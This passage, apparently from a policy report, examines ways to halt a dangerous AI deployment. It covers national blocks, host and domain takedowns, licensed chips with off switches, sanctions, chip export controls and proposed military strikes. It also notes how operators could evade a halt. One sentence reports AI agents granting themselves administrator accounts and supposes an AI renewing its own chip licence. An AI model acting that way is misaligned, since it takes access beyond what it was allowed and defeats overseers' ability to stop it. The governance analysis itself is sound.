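Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did the same the next day. Malaysia's communications regulator had already been in contact with X, Musk's social network, which has Grok built in. Marketing-Interactive (2026) quotes the regulator's complaint that X's replies relied on users reporting bad images and did not address the risks in Grok's design. The regulator said it would keep the block until X had effective safeguards.

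Malaysia restored access to Grok after nearly two weeks, once X had promised "additional preventive and security measures", according to The News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot*. Indonesia followed around 1 February. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026) quotes an official who said X had introduced several "layered" measures and the government would keep checking them. Indonesia also reserved the right to suspend Grok again.

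The blocks probably led X to make its promises to these two governments, but they had less to do with what xAI changed elsewhere. xAI had limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers on 8 January, before either block (BOL News, *Grok AI temporary restricted in Malaysia over explicit content*, 2026). It also promised the Philippines that it would remove pornographic content from the local version, and in late January the EU opened an investigation. So many governments complained in the same month that nobody can tell what the two temporary blocks would have achieved alone.

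The regulators do not appear to have published counts of sexualised images before and after the blocks. The 8 January limit reduced the number of people who could make these images by restricting the tool to paying users. The blocks may have prevented some abuse by users in Indonesia and Malaysia, at least by those without a VPN. They could not protect a Malaysian woman from someone in another country who uploaded her photograph, because preventing that required xAI to change Grok for users everywhere.

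## Cutting off computing power and online infrastructure

A national block leaves the model's servers running. If the operator is unknown or refuses to switch them off, authorities can go through intermediaries such as the web host or payment company. Researchers have published little about doing this to an AI service, but police and technology companies have taken criminal websites offline this way for years.

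### Hosts, domain names and payments

The most direct method is to go to the company hosting the system. Investigators usually start with an IP address the system has used. Public records show which hosting company controls the address, and the company can look up which customer was using it at the time. It can then suspend that customer's account, which stops the rented machines, and keep a copy of their disks as evidence. Hosts' terms of service generally allow this, so a willing host doesn't have to wait for a court order. If the host refuses, police need an order from a court with authority over it, which can take a long time when the host is abroad.

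Operators often hide their host from the public by routing traffic through a protection service such as Cloudflare, but Cloudflare can still identify the host. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions an operator whose arrest in 2018 began with an investigation of his Cloudflare service and the Google account linked to it.

Seizing a domain name is easier but does less. The company that registered the name redirects it to a police notice, so visitors can no longer reach the site at its usual address. The server keeps running, so the operator can buy another name for a few dollars and reopen.

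Payment companies can refuse to handle an operator's money. When PayPal closed accounts linked to websites that sell cyberattacks, only 11% of PayPal customers at vDOS, a large site of this kind, switched to Bitcoin (research summarised in Collier, Thomas et al., *Booting the Booters*, 2019). Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

A company that sells access to a model needs a host, a web address and a way to collect payments. Seizing a domain or blocking payments would not stop a gang that runs a model for its own use, because the gang needs only the computers.

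### Police action against attack-for-hire sites

Researchers have measured takedowns most thoroughly for booters. These websites let customers, many of them teenagers, pay a few dollars a month to knock other people's websites or home connections offline with a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods the target with traffic. Researchers count these attacks by running decoy computers that look useful to attackers and recording every attempt to misuse them. They can therefore measure whether a takedown reduced attacks, which is very hard to do for most online crime.

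Collier and colleagues used the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then measured how far the actual number fell after police or companies intervened. Vu and colleagues applied a similar method to four datasets to study two later rounds of seizures. The table shows Collier and colleagues' results for 2016 to 2018 and Vu and colleagues' for 2022 and 2023.

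| Action | Fall in attacks | Duration | Where activity moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section and bans adverts (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks | Booters' own channels on Discord and Telegram, and a smaller forum |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks | New booters, after about two weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks | Mainly one large booter that survived |
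| FBI seizes 49 domains (December 2022) | 20–40% | About 6 weeks at most | Probably new, smaller booters |
| US authorities seize 13 domains (May 2023) | No clear fall | None | The same booters under new domain names |

A 32% fall for ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as stopping all of them for 3.2 weeks, or 6% of a year's total. The much larger operation in 2022 prevented between 2% and 5% by the same calculation. These figures may be too high, because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. The durations are also approximate, and Vu and colleagues say attacks took about six weeks to recover in 2018, not ten.

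The 2018 operation was probably so effective with only 15 domains because it closed two of the three largest booters. Customers still had many to choose from, as *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the same operation, identified 58 booter domains under .com, .net and .org alone. As the market recovered, the remaining large booter took about 60% of it, and in March one of the closed sites returned under a similar name.

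In December 2022, the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters (websites that sell denial-of-service attacks), about half of those then operating. Twenty-five came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors than before. The number of attacks was still back to normal within six weeks, so the drop in visits to those sites overstated the operation's lasting effect. Some customers had evidently found other services. About a quarter of the IP addresses that visited the seized sites had tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives.

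The second round of seizures, in May 2023, hit 11 booters, and all of them returned. Nine had also been seized in the first round and had learned from it, typically getting their sites back online within an hour of registering a new domain. Operators had also started moving to registrars outside the United States. American registrars had registered 88% of the domains seized in the first round but only 69% of those in the second.

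An AI operator that expects to lose its host could prepare by keeping copies of the model and accounts at several companies. The first halt is therefore likely to be the most effective, and using it on a false alarm may make a later, necessary halt less effective.

The HackForums ban had the longest effect in the table. It removed the place where customers found booters, though it took none of them offline. The ban followed a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent, weeks after the arrest of vDOS's operators, which may have contributed to the effect. If a similar meeting place for AI, such as Hugging Face, removed a dangerous open-weight model, existing copies would still work, but fewer newcomers would come across it.

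Authorities can also deter customers without seizing anything. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. During that time, attacks on American targets kept rising but attacks on British targets stopped growing. They began growing again soon after the adverts ended. Such warnings may deter teenagers who think booters are legal but are unlikely to deter professional criminals.

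Takedowns can also provoke retaliation. After police seized Webstresser, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks. Collier and colleagues think its customers were taking revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

### Microsoft and No-IP

In June 2014, Microsoft tried to cut off criminals who were using No-IP, a small American company, and also cut off millions of its other customers. A home internet connection's IP address changes from time to time, which makes it hard to reach a computer or camera there from elsewhere. No-IP gives each customer a fixed name, called a hostname, and keeps it pointed at the current address. Criminals used these hostnames to stay in contact with computers they had infected. According to Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals, Innocents Alike*, Microsoft had found that No-IP accounted for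 93% of the use of such services by two common types of malware.

Microsoft sued in a federal court in Nevada without telling No-IP. It argued that No-IP had repeatedly failed to stop the abuse and that a warning would give the criminals time to move. The judge ordered 23 of No-IP's domains transferred to Microsoft, which planned to block the malicious hostnames and let the others work as usual.

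Microsoft's servers could not handle No-IP's usual billions of requests a day. Nearly five million hostnames stopped working, and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). Microsoft blamed a "technical error". One customer commented that he had lost access to the cameras he used to check on his infirm mother, who lived alone.

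Microsoft had given the court a list of more than 18,000 malicious hostnames. No-IP told Krebs on Security (2014), a security news site, that only a little over 2,000 of them were still active. Roughly 2,000 other hostnames went offline for every active malicious one.

Microsoft agreed to return the domains two days after the seizure, but the last users were offline for nearly a week, as Lemos (2014) reported in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*. In the settlement, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not been knowingly involved in the crimes.

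The seizure did disrupt criminals. The security company Kaspersky wrote on its blog, Securelist (2014), that it was a major blow to many of their operations, but expected them to switch to hacked websites and direct IP addresses. Nobody seems to have measured how long the disruption lasted.

The digital-rights group EFF blames much of the damage on the secret hearing. The judge heard only from Microsoft, which suggested that the domains might have no innocent users, a claim No-IP could have corrected immediately. The EFF writer was a No-IP customer who lost service, but his argument is sound. Although Microsoft had a reason to hide the case from the criminals, it had no good reason to hide it from No-IP, whose service they were using. No-IP says it would have closed the malicious accounts itself if Microsoft had sent it the list.

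A cloud company could do the same with an AI deployment, since it knows which machines belong to which customer. If authorities instead seized a whole data centre or a range of IP addresses, they would cut off every other business using it. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, warned at the time that someone could use Microsoft's reasoning against large cloud services, because criminals also spread malware through them.

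### Finding, checking and switching off chips

If an operator can keep moving to new hosts, authorities may want to control the chips directly. For a coordinated halt, they would need to locate the chips, check what they are used for and switch them off. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues graded the technology for each task. A "high" grade means that no technological hurdle remains, while "low" means that no working prototype exists.

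Tracking new chips as manufacturers ship them and inspecting data centres both get high grades. Chips that securely report their own location get a low grade. A measure with a high grade may not be in use, and manufacturers' records would not include smuggled chips.

Monitoring or restricting chips at the data-centre level also gets a high grade. Inspectors could, for example, limit the connections between chips or use outside measurements to work out what kind of job the chips are doing. Controls built into the chips get a low grade, as does software monitoring, which operators may find easier to get around.

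Chip-based controls would matter most where a government has no inspectors on site, since a government that does can already have a data centre switched off. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module in each advanced data-centre chip. The module would check whether the chip's basic software is up to date and whether the chip holds a valid operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. A regulator could then halt a deployment by refusing to renew the licences of the chips running it.

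An expiring licence has an advantage over a remote stop command. An operator could avoid receiving a command by disconnecting the chips from the internet, but the licence would run out anyway.

Much of this technology exists in some form. iPhones use a security module to keep out unauthorised apps, and Google uses similar modules to check remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. Fist (2024) notes that Nvidia's AI chips already have such modules, and that researchers showed in 2023 how the security module in an Intel processor could restrict the use of an AI model.

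However, companies designed most of these modules on the assumption that the chip's owner would not try to break them. An operator resisting a halt would have the chips in its own building and could hire experts to open them. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the modules secure enough. In September 2026, Axios still described the licensed chip as a proposal. CNAS probably sounds more optimistic than Barnett and colleagues because the parts already exist, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a determined owner. Even after manufacturers started selling licensed chips, older chips that need no licence would keep working for years.

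Other proposals are less useful against a model that is already running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to stop companies from training models above a certain size, which would include chips that cap the amount of computation. A cap can block the training of a leading model because training takes an enormous amount of computation in one project, but using the finished model takes far less at a time, and an operator can spread the work over many sites.

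A licence also controls a chip, not the model running on it. Cloud companies routinely move work between machines, so a regulator trying to stop one model would need the cloud company to identify the chips running it. Otherwise, the regulator would have to stop other customers' work as well.

### New dangers of an off switch

Licence length involves a trade-off. Suppose licences last 30 days and expire on different dates. If a regulator stops renewing them, the average chip keeps running for 15 days, which is too long in an emergency. With one-hour licences, the average chip stops after half an hour.

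If the system that renews the licences broke down for six hours, fewer than 1% of chips with 30-day licences would stop, assuming each licence renews on the day it expires. With one-hour licences, every chip would stop within the hour, including those that run hospital software. Microsoft's servers failed in a similar way in 2014, when they had to answer requests for every No-IP customer to block a few. Regulators could reduce this risk by running several independent renewal systems, or by requiring short licences only for the chips that run the most dangerous models.

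The renewal system would also be an obvious target for attackers. Anyone who stole the secret key used to sign licences could keep any chip running, and a halt would fail. An attacker able to block renewals could shut down a rival country's data centres or hold them to ransom. An AI system that can give itself administrator accounts, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, might also be able to renew its own licence.

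Whoever controls the licences would have power over every country that uses the chips. CNAS points out that the supply chain for the most advanced chips runs through a small number of allied countries, so only they would have to agree on the design. That makes the plan easier to carry out but gives other countries a reason to distrust it. When the United States restricted Fable 5, its allies lost access within hours. A foreign government might reasonably worry that Washington could do the same to its data centres during a trade dispute, and might buy less advanced chips that have no switch.

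Requiring several countries to approve a shutdown would make abuse harder. It would also make an emergency shutdown slower and let any country with a veto protect its own companies.

CNAS argued in 2024 that licensed chips need no secret monitoring or "back doors", but acknowledged later that year that whether chip-based controls are desirable depends on their design (CNAS, 2024). Buyers have been suspicious of such controls before. In the 1990s, the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let officials obtain the keys, and hardly anyone wanted it.

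### Large models and small ones

Booters recover quickly because their operators can easily replace everything they lose. A company that serves a leading AI model to millions of people can't easily replace its computing power, because it needs thousands of data-centre chips and few hosts have that many to spare. Most of those hosts are large companies that would obey a court order. Cutting off the company's computing power could therefore keep the service offline for months, as long as hosts in other countries cooperate.

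The same scarcity offers much less protection against someone who needs only one copy. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so one copy fits on 13 chips, or two standard servers. A criminal group with the weights could rent those servers under a false name from one of many cloud companies. If the company closed the account, the group could rent two more elsewhere, much as booter operators buy another domain.

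Cloud companies could make this harder by checking customers' identities and sharing the names of those they have cut off. Licensed chips would help only if the regulator could tell those 13 chips apart from the millions doing legitimate work.

Small open-weight models may run without any intermediary. A model with eight billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, where no cloud company can cut it off. The CNAS proposal is mainly for data-centre chips. Barnett and colleagues give monitoring of personal computers a low grade and hope that governments can exempt them. They think this exemption may not be possible if dangerous models have already spread or come to need very little computing power.

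## Sanctions and chip export controls against foreign developers

If a developer owns its data centres and its country protects it, other governments cannot give it orders or have a foreign host cut it off. They can still cut off its suppliers and customers or put pressure on the country protecting it. Governments have used economic coercion against each other for more than a century, and researchers still disagree about how often it works. Since October 2022, the United States has also used a newer tool against China, a ban on exporting the most advanced AI chips.

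### What a government can do to a foreign developer

A government can freeze a foreign developer's assets by ordering its own banks to block any money they hold for the developer. This does little to a company that keeps its money in its own country, so governments usually also ban dealings with the company. The developer then loses its customers, app stores and cloud partners in the sanctioning country.

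A trade blacklist does less. When the US Commerce Department puts a company on its Entity List, exporters need a licence to send it American goods or technology, and they rarely get one, but Americans can still buy from the company. The department listed the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025. The company later released GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that competed with Fable 5 in June 2026. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it launched another model in August at 15 cents per million input tokens (words or parts of words).

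The United States can reach a company that has no American suppliers by threatening third parties. Under secondary sanctions, a foreign bank that handles a blacklisted company's payments risks losing access to the dollar system. American export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American tools. In 2020, this rule forced the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to stop making chips for the Chinese company Huawei.

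Sanctions and export controls can work quickly against a company that needs constant deliveries. In April 2018, the Commerce Department banned American firms from supplying the Chinese phone maker ZTE, which had broken the terms of an earlier sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. By July it had paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board, and the department lifted the ban. But the phones ZTE had already sold kept working, and an AI model on installed chips could similarly keep running after a ban.

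A ban on dealing with a popular developer also hurts the sanctioning country's own companies. Nolan reports that the American legal technology firm Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and that Thomson Reuters built one on Alibaba's Qwen. A broad ban could leave such firms unsure whether they may keep using weights they already downloaded.

### Compellence, denial and the time they take

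A government can use freezes, blacklists and bans for compellence by promising to lift them once the developer withdraws its model, although a chip ban works mainly through denial. It can also aim these measures at the developer's home state, hoping that the state will order the shutdown.

*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) distinguishes economic sanctions from strategic embargoes. It uses "economic sanctions" only for measures that hurt a country's economy to make its government change political course. A strategic embargo withholds particular goods to keep an adversary from improving its armed forces, and does not necessarily aim to win a concession. The American chip controls are mostly a strategic embargo, so their success depends on how much computing power China has rather than on whether its government gives in.

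Sanctions and chip export controls are both slow against a system that is already running. Economic damage takes time to build up, and the target's leaders then have to decide that it outweighs what they would give up by complying. In December 1990, the sanctions researchers Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott told Congress that sanctions would probably get Iraq out of Kuwait, but only after one or two years. In the collection of more than 1,400 cases described in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014), the average length is 2.4 years. The true average is longer, because that figure leaves out cases that had not ended. If a model would do most of its harm within a year, a developer that gave in after 2.4 years would be too late to prevent most of it.

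Export controls work slowly because a developer can keep using the chips it already has. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, needs 20,000 of them to run a dangerous service, and loses a tenth of its remaining chips to breakdowns each year. With no new deliveries, it could keep the service running for 15 years, though it would have to stop training larger models long before that.

### A success rate of a third, or of one in twenty

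The 1990 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, contains the most widely used estimate of how often sanctions succeed. It counts 40 successes in 115 cases from 1914 to 1990, or about 34%. Pape reviewed those 40 cases and accepted five as successes, which lowers the rate to about 4%.

The two counts differ mainly in how they treat outcomes that had causes besides sanctions. Hufbauer and his colleagues gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and called 9 or more a success, so a "somewhat successful" result (3) to which sanctions made a "modest" contribution (3) counts. Pape counts a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demands after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and there is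 no more credible explanation for the concession.

Pape removed 18 cases because he thought force had decided them. In six of these the target lost a war, in seven it gave in to a military threat, and in five a foreign-backed coup or assassination brought down the government. He removed another eight because the target made no meaningful concession, six because they were trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and three because the evidence was unclear. Restoring the 18 force cases would raise the rate to 20%, so they account for about half of the gap.

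Some of those 18 cases are debatable. In 1956, Britain and France withdrew from the Suez Canal under American financial pressure and a Soviet nuclear threat. Pape attributes the withdrawal entirely to the Soviet threat, citing evidence that the British prime minister feared nuclear war, but many historians give more weight to the American refusal to support the pound. Pape's argument is stronger for the overthrow of governments, where Hufbauer and his colleagues reported their best results, 11 successes in 21 attempts. Pape attributed nine of those 11 to force. It is hard to credit sanctions with removing South Vietnam's president in 1963, for example, because his own generals killed him in a coup after American officials told them the United States would not oppose it.

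Elliott replied that governments normally combine sanctions with other kinds of pressure, so it makes little sense to count only the cases where sanctions worked alone. Hufbauer later wrote, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, that success is "in the eye of the beholder". Both counts are useful, but Pape's is more relevant to a government that hopes sanctions will let it avoid using force.

Morgan and colleagues show that the success rate of sanctions depends heavily on how success is defined. The target gave in partly or fully in 27% of their 1,412 cases. The rate rises to 56% if negotiated settlements also count as successes and cases with unknown outcomes are excluded. On the narrower definition, sanctions by several countries acting together succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for sanctions by one country.

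None of these cases involved an AI system. The nearest equivalents are probably demands that a government give up something it considers vital to its security. Hufbauer and his colleagues classed these as demands for major policy changes, and even by their generous scoring, sanctions achieved such changes in only a quarter of attempts. Pape adds that nationalism makes people willing to bear hardship, and that a modern state can find substitutes or shift the burden onto groups with little power. China could do both to protect a developer it regarded as important.

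### Why threats succeed more often than sanctions

Hufbauer and his colleagues left out almost all threats that a government never had to carry out. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) looked for such threats in American disputes over trade barriers, workers' rights and the environment, where the law requires officials to make threats openly. The table shows how often the other country made significant concessions in his 195 cases.

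| Subject of the dispute | Threat only | Success rate | Sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 cases | 56% | 15 cases | 33% |
| Labour standards | 26 cases | 58% | 7 cases | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 38 cases | 92% | 38 cases | 53% |
| All | 135 cases | 67% | 60 cases | 42% |

This doesn't mean that carrying out a threat makes it less effective. Sanctions cost both sides money, so a target that would rather give in than endure them has every reason to do so before they start. The targets that end up sanctioned are mostly those that had already decided to hold out. Researchers call this a selection effect.

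In a hypothetical example, a government threatens 100 foreign developers with a ban, and 60 withdraw their models. It bans the other 40, and 10 of those then withdraw their models. Counting only the bans gives a success rate of 25%, although 70 of the 100 developers complied.

Drezner acknowledges that officials can avoid making threats they expect to fail, so his figures may overstate how well threats work. His cases also concern matters such as fishing nets and import rules, over which few governments would risk much. Morgan and colleagues' broader collection, which includes security disputes, suggests a smaller gap between threats and imposed sanctions. Counting negotiated settlements as successes, 262 of the 567 cases that ended with a threat succeeded (46%), compared with 314 of the 845 in which a government went on to impose sanctions (37%).

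Governments should therefore threaten sanctions on an AI developer early and state what it must do to avoid them. A commercial developer that wants American or European customers has a lot to lose, as OpenAI did in Italy. DeepSeek, which told the Italian regulator that European law did not apply to it, had less to lose. But a threat gives a determined developer time to stockpile chips, move its money or publish the model's weights, which it could not take back.

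### Deaths in sanctioned countries

Sanctions on a whole country can kill people who have no influence over its government. When they reduce a state's revenue and foreign earnings, hospitals have less money and importers struggle to pay for medicine and food. Banks may also refuse legal payments because they fear accidentally violating the sanctions.

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (The Lancet Global Health), compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021, before, during and after sanctions by the United States, the European Union or the United Nations. They estimate that unilateral sanctions, meaning American or European ones without a matching UN programme, caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021 (95% confidence interval 368,000 to 761,000). That would be 3.6% of all deaths in the sanctioned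 countries and more than five times the number of people who died in battle worldwide.

Such estimates are difficult because governments tend to sanction countries that are already in trouble, and a war or a corrupt government can cause both the sanctions and the deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore gave more weight to unsanctioned countries that resembled the sanctioned ones, and adjusted for income, schooling, democracy and war. They also found that death rates were not unusual in the three years before sanctions began, but infant mortality was about 6% higher in the first three years afterwards and about 10% higher from the seventh year on.

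In another test, the researchers used countries' votes at the United Nations. The United States and Europe rarely sanction countries that vote with them, and those votes should not directly affect whether babies survive. The approach is sensible, but governments that quarrel with the West may also manage their economies worse. The researchers tried to account for this by adding measures of economic policy, and most of their results held.

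*Sanctioned to Death?* (Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier, 2021) found that in 98 poorer countries, UN sanctions shortened life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years and American ones by 0.4 to 0.5. A newer study found the opposite pattern, with no significant effect of UN sanctions. *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025) broadly supports the newer study but says that researchers need to explain the difference. Until they do, it is hard to say which kind of sanctions does more harm.

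Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, points out that Iran has faced some of the longest and most extensive sanctions in the world, yet its life expectancy shows no clear break when the sanctions changed. He suggests that the health system and families absorbed some of the damage before it showed up as deaths. An earlier study of Iran that he co-wrote found repeated problems with the supply and cost of medicine.

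Critics can also point to the researchers' interests. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, funded the study, and Rodríguez has been an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela. Weisbrot had already attributed more than 40,000 Venezuelan deaths to American sanctions in a 2019 paper with the economist Jeffrey Sachs. Brookings' *Revisiting the evidence* called that paper's method unfit for estimating the sanctions' effects. This criticism doesn't apply to the 2025 study, which uses much better methods.

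Economists still disagree about how much sanctions contributed to Venezuela's collapse. Santos and colleagues argue that most of the fall in the country's income came before the economic sanctions. Rodríguez (2026), in *The Role of Sanctions in Venezuela's Collapse*, calls that false and says their conclusion would also require ignoring oil prices. A worldwide total is bound to be rough if specialists cannot agree on what would have happened without sanctions in one well-studied country. The confidence interval covers chance variation in the data, but not the possibility that the comparison countries were poorly chosen. The evidence that broad sanctions kill people is strong, but the figure of 564,000 is much less certain.

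Freezing one AI developer's accounts or denying it chips would hardly affect a country's medicine supply. That supply would be at risk if these measures failed and governments then sanctioned the whole economy of the state sheltering the developer. People in that state may well blame the foreign governments. A state with a veto in the UN Security Council, such as China or Russia, could also block UN sanctions.

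Sanctions also hurt the economies of the countries that impose them. One estimate from the 1990s put lost American exports at up to $18 billion a year. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026) compares countries that sanctioned Russia over Ukraine with countries that did not, and finds higher consumer prices than expected in 41 of the 42 that did. The paper warns that attributing the higher prices to sanctions depends on the comparison being fair. Many of the 42 also lost Russian gas, and Russia itself cut off part of that supply.

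### How the chip controls have changed since 2022

The October 2022 controls covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another, which mattered most for training large models. Nvidia, the main manufacturer, responded by selling China a version with slower connections, the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department extended the controls to the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rules.

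The H20 has far less computing speed than the chips it replaced but plenty of fast memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running finished ones. For a year and a half, China could therefore legally buy chips well suited to keeping a deployed system running.

The US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. In August, the Trump administration agreed to grant the licences in return for 15% of the sales revenue. In December, Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw speed, for 25% of the revenue. A chip ban can only deny a rival computing power if it lasts, and these reversals gave Chinese firms more chances to stockpile chips. They also suggest that the US government sees the controls partly as something it can bargain with.

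### The case that the controls worked

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the capacity they could identify and China had 15%, though their data covered only 10–20% of the world total. Export controls explain only part of the difference, because American companies also spend far more on chips.

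Chinese developers have themselves complained about the chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem, and that money never had been. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power and left little for research. His remark suggests that a developer short of chips keeps its existing service running and delays the next model.

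Chinese production did not fill the gap at first. Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so its factories have to use older machines that produce a higher share of faulty chips. Kessler had reason to present his bureau's controls as effective, but he also warned Congress not to take comfort in the number, because China was catching up quickly.

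### What got through

Smugglers have supplied a good share of the chips that export controls block. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that they had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips, a modest supply for a national AI industry, would be enough to run more than 700 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 13 chips each, far more than one dangerous deployment would need.

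Huawei also got around the rule that had cut it off from TSMC. According to a 2025 report by the think tank CSIS, TSMC filled other companies' orders for more than two million processor parts that ended up with Huawei. Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, which requires no smuggling.

More efficient software lets a developer do more with the chips it has. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had used 2,048 H800s and cost about $5.6 million, a fraction of what people thought leading American laboratories were spending. That figure excluded earlier research and the price of the chips. The H800s were legal when they went on sale, so V3 is better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rules than of what China could do without Nvidia. DeepSeek's engineers responded directly to the controls by writing special code to cope with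 the chips' slower connections, but American developers can use the same techniques on more and better chips.

By August 2026, Chinese developers' models were close behind American ones in capability. Nolan describes Kimi K3 as performing close to the leading American models on programming and agent tasks, and cites a Hugging Face finding that the most capable open-weight model came from China in almost every month of the year. If the controls were meant to keep China from getting dangerous capabilities, they have at best delayed it. They may still limit how many people Chinese companies can serve.

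Chip export controls also don't stop a Chinese model from running outside China. According to Nolan, Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to offer Kimi K3 on their clouds for a share of the revenue. If those deals went through, the model would run on American chips in US data centres even if Washington blocked all chip sales to Moonshot.

### Self-sufficiency and retaliation

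Critics of the controls argue that they gave China's chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies overwhelmingly preferred Nvidia's chips and software and had little reason to use Huawei's. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He has billions of dollars in sales at stake, and Chinese officials contributed to that loss by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20. But their decision supports the critics' argument, because it shows that the government is willing to accept a shortage now to avoid depending on American suppliers later. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026.

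China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a large state investment fund for chips in 2014 and made them a priority of its industrial plan in 2015. The ban on finished chips probably sped up China's efforts, and the ban on chipmaking machines probably slowed them down. The size of the acceleration is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe how quickly Huawei would have grown without the American ban. If both effects are real, a government that wanted to keep its leverage would do better to sell the chips and withhold the machines, but it would then be supplying the computing power for the systems it fears.

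Export controls can also provoke retaliation. In December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its export rules on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025, after the United States extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for products from cars to missiles. A dispute over who may own AI chips could therefore have left American carmakers short of magnets. That November, the two governments suspended the subsidiary rule and the rare-earth controls for a year.

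## Sabotage and military strikes

Sanctions and chip controls take months or years to affect a developer that already has its chips. A state that thinks a foreign AI system is too dangerous to wait that long could instead damage the equipment it runs on through covert sabotage or open military strikes. No government appears to have attacked a data centre to stop an AI model. The main arguments for doing so come from two proposals about AI development, and most of the evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. Iran's strikes on commercial data centres in 2026 add some evidence about what else fails when drones or missiles hit a data centre.

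### A treaty backed by airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. He expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI with current methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. His TIME essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) proposes an international agreement to prevent this. Countries would shut down all large clusters of AI chips and stop all large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. They would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as better algorithms let developers do more with less. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, Yudkowsky writes, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

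Yudkowsky wants governments to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and he wants allied nuclear-armed countries to run some risk of such an exchange. The risk comes from bombing data centres in a country that has nuclear weapons. He doesn't propose using nuclear weapons on the data centres.

The risk that a strike leads to nuclear war depends mostly on which countries sign the treaty. If the United States, China and Russia all joined, the likely violators would be smaller states with little ability to retaliate, and they would know in advance which actions would lead to a strike. If China stayed out, the treaty's enforcement clause would commit members to attacking a nuclear power. Yudkowsky's reasoning would still support the strike, because he is nearly certain of the catastrophe it would prevent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and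 the chance of nuclear war after a strike at 10% could reasonably oppose it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme that needs no treaty to start with. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

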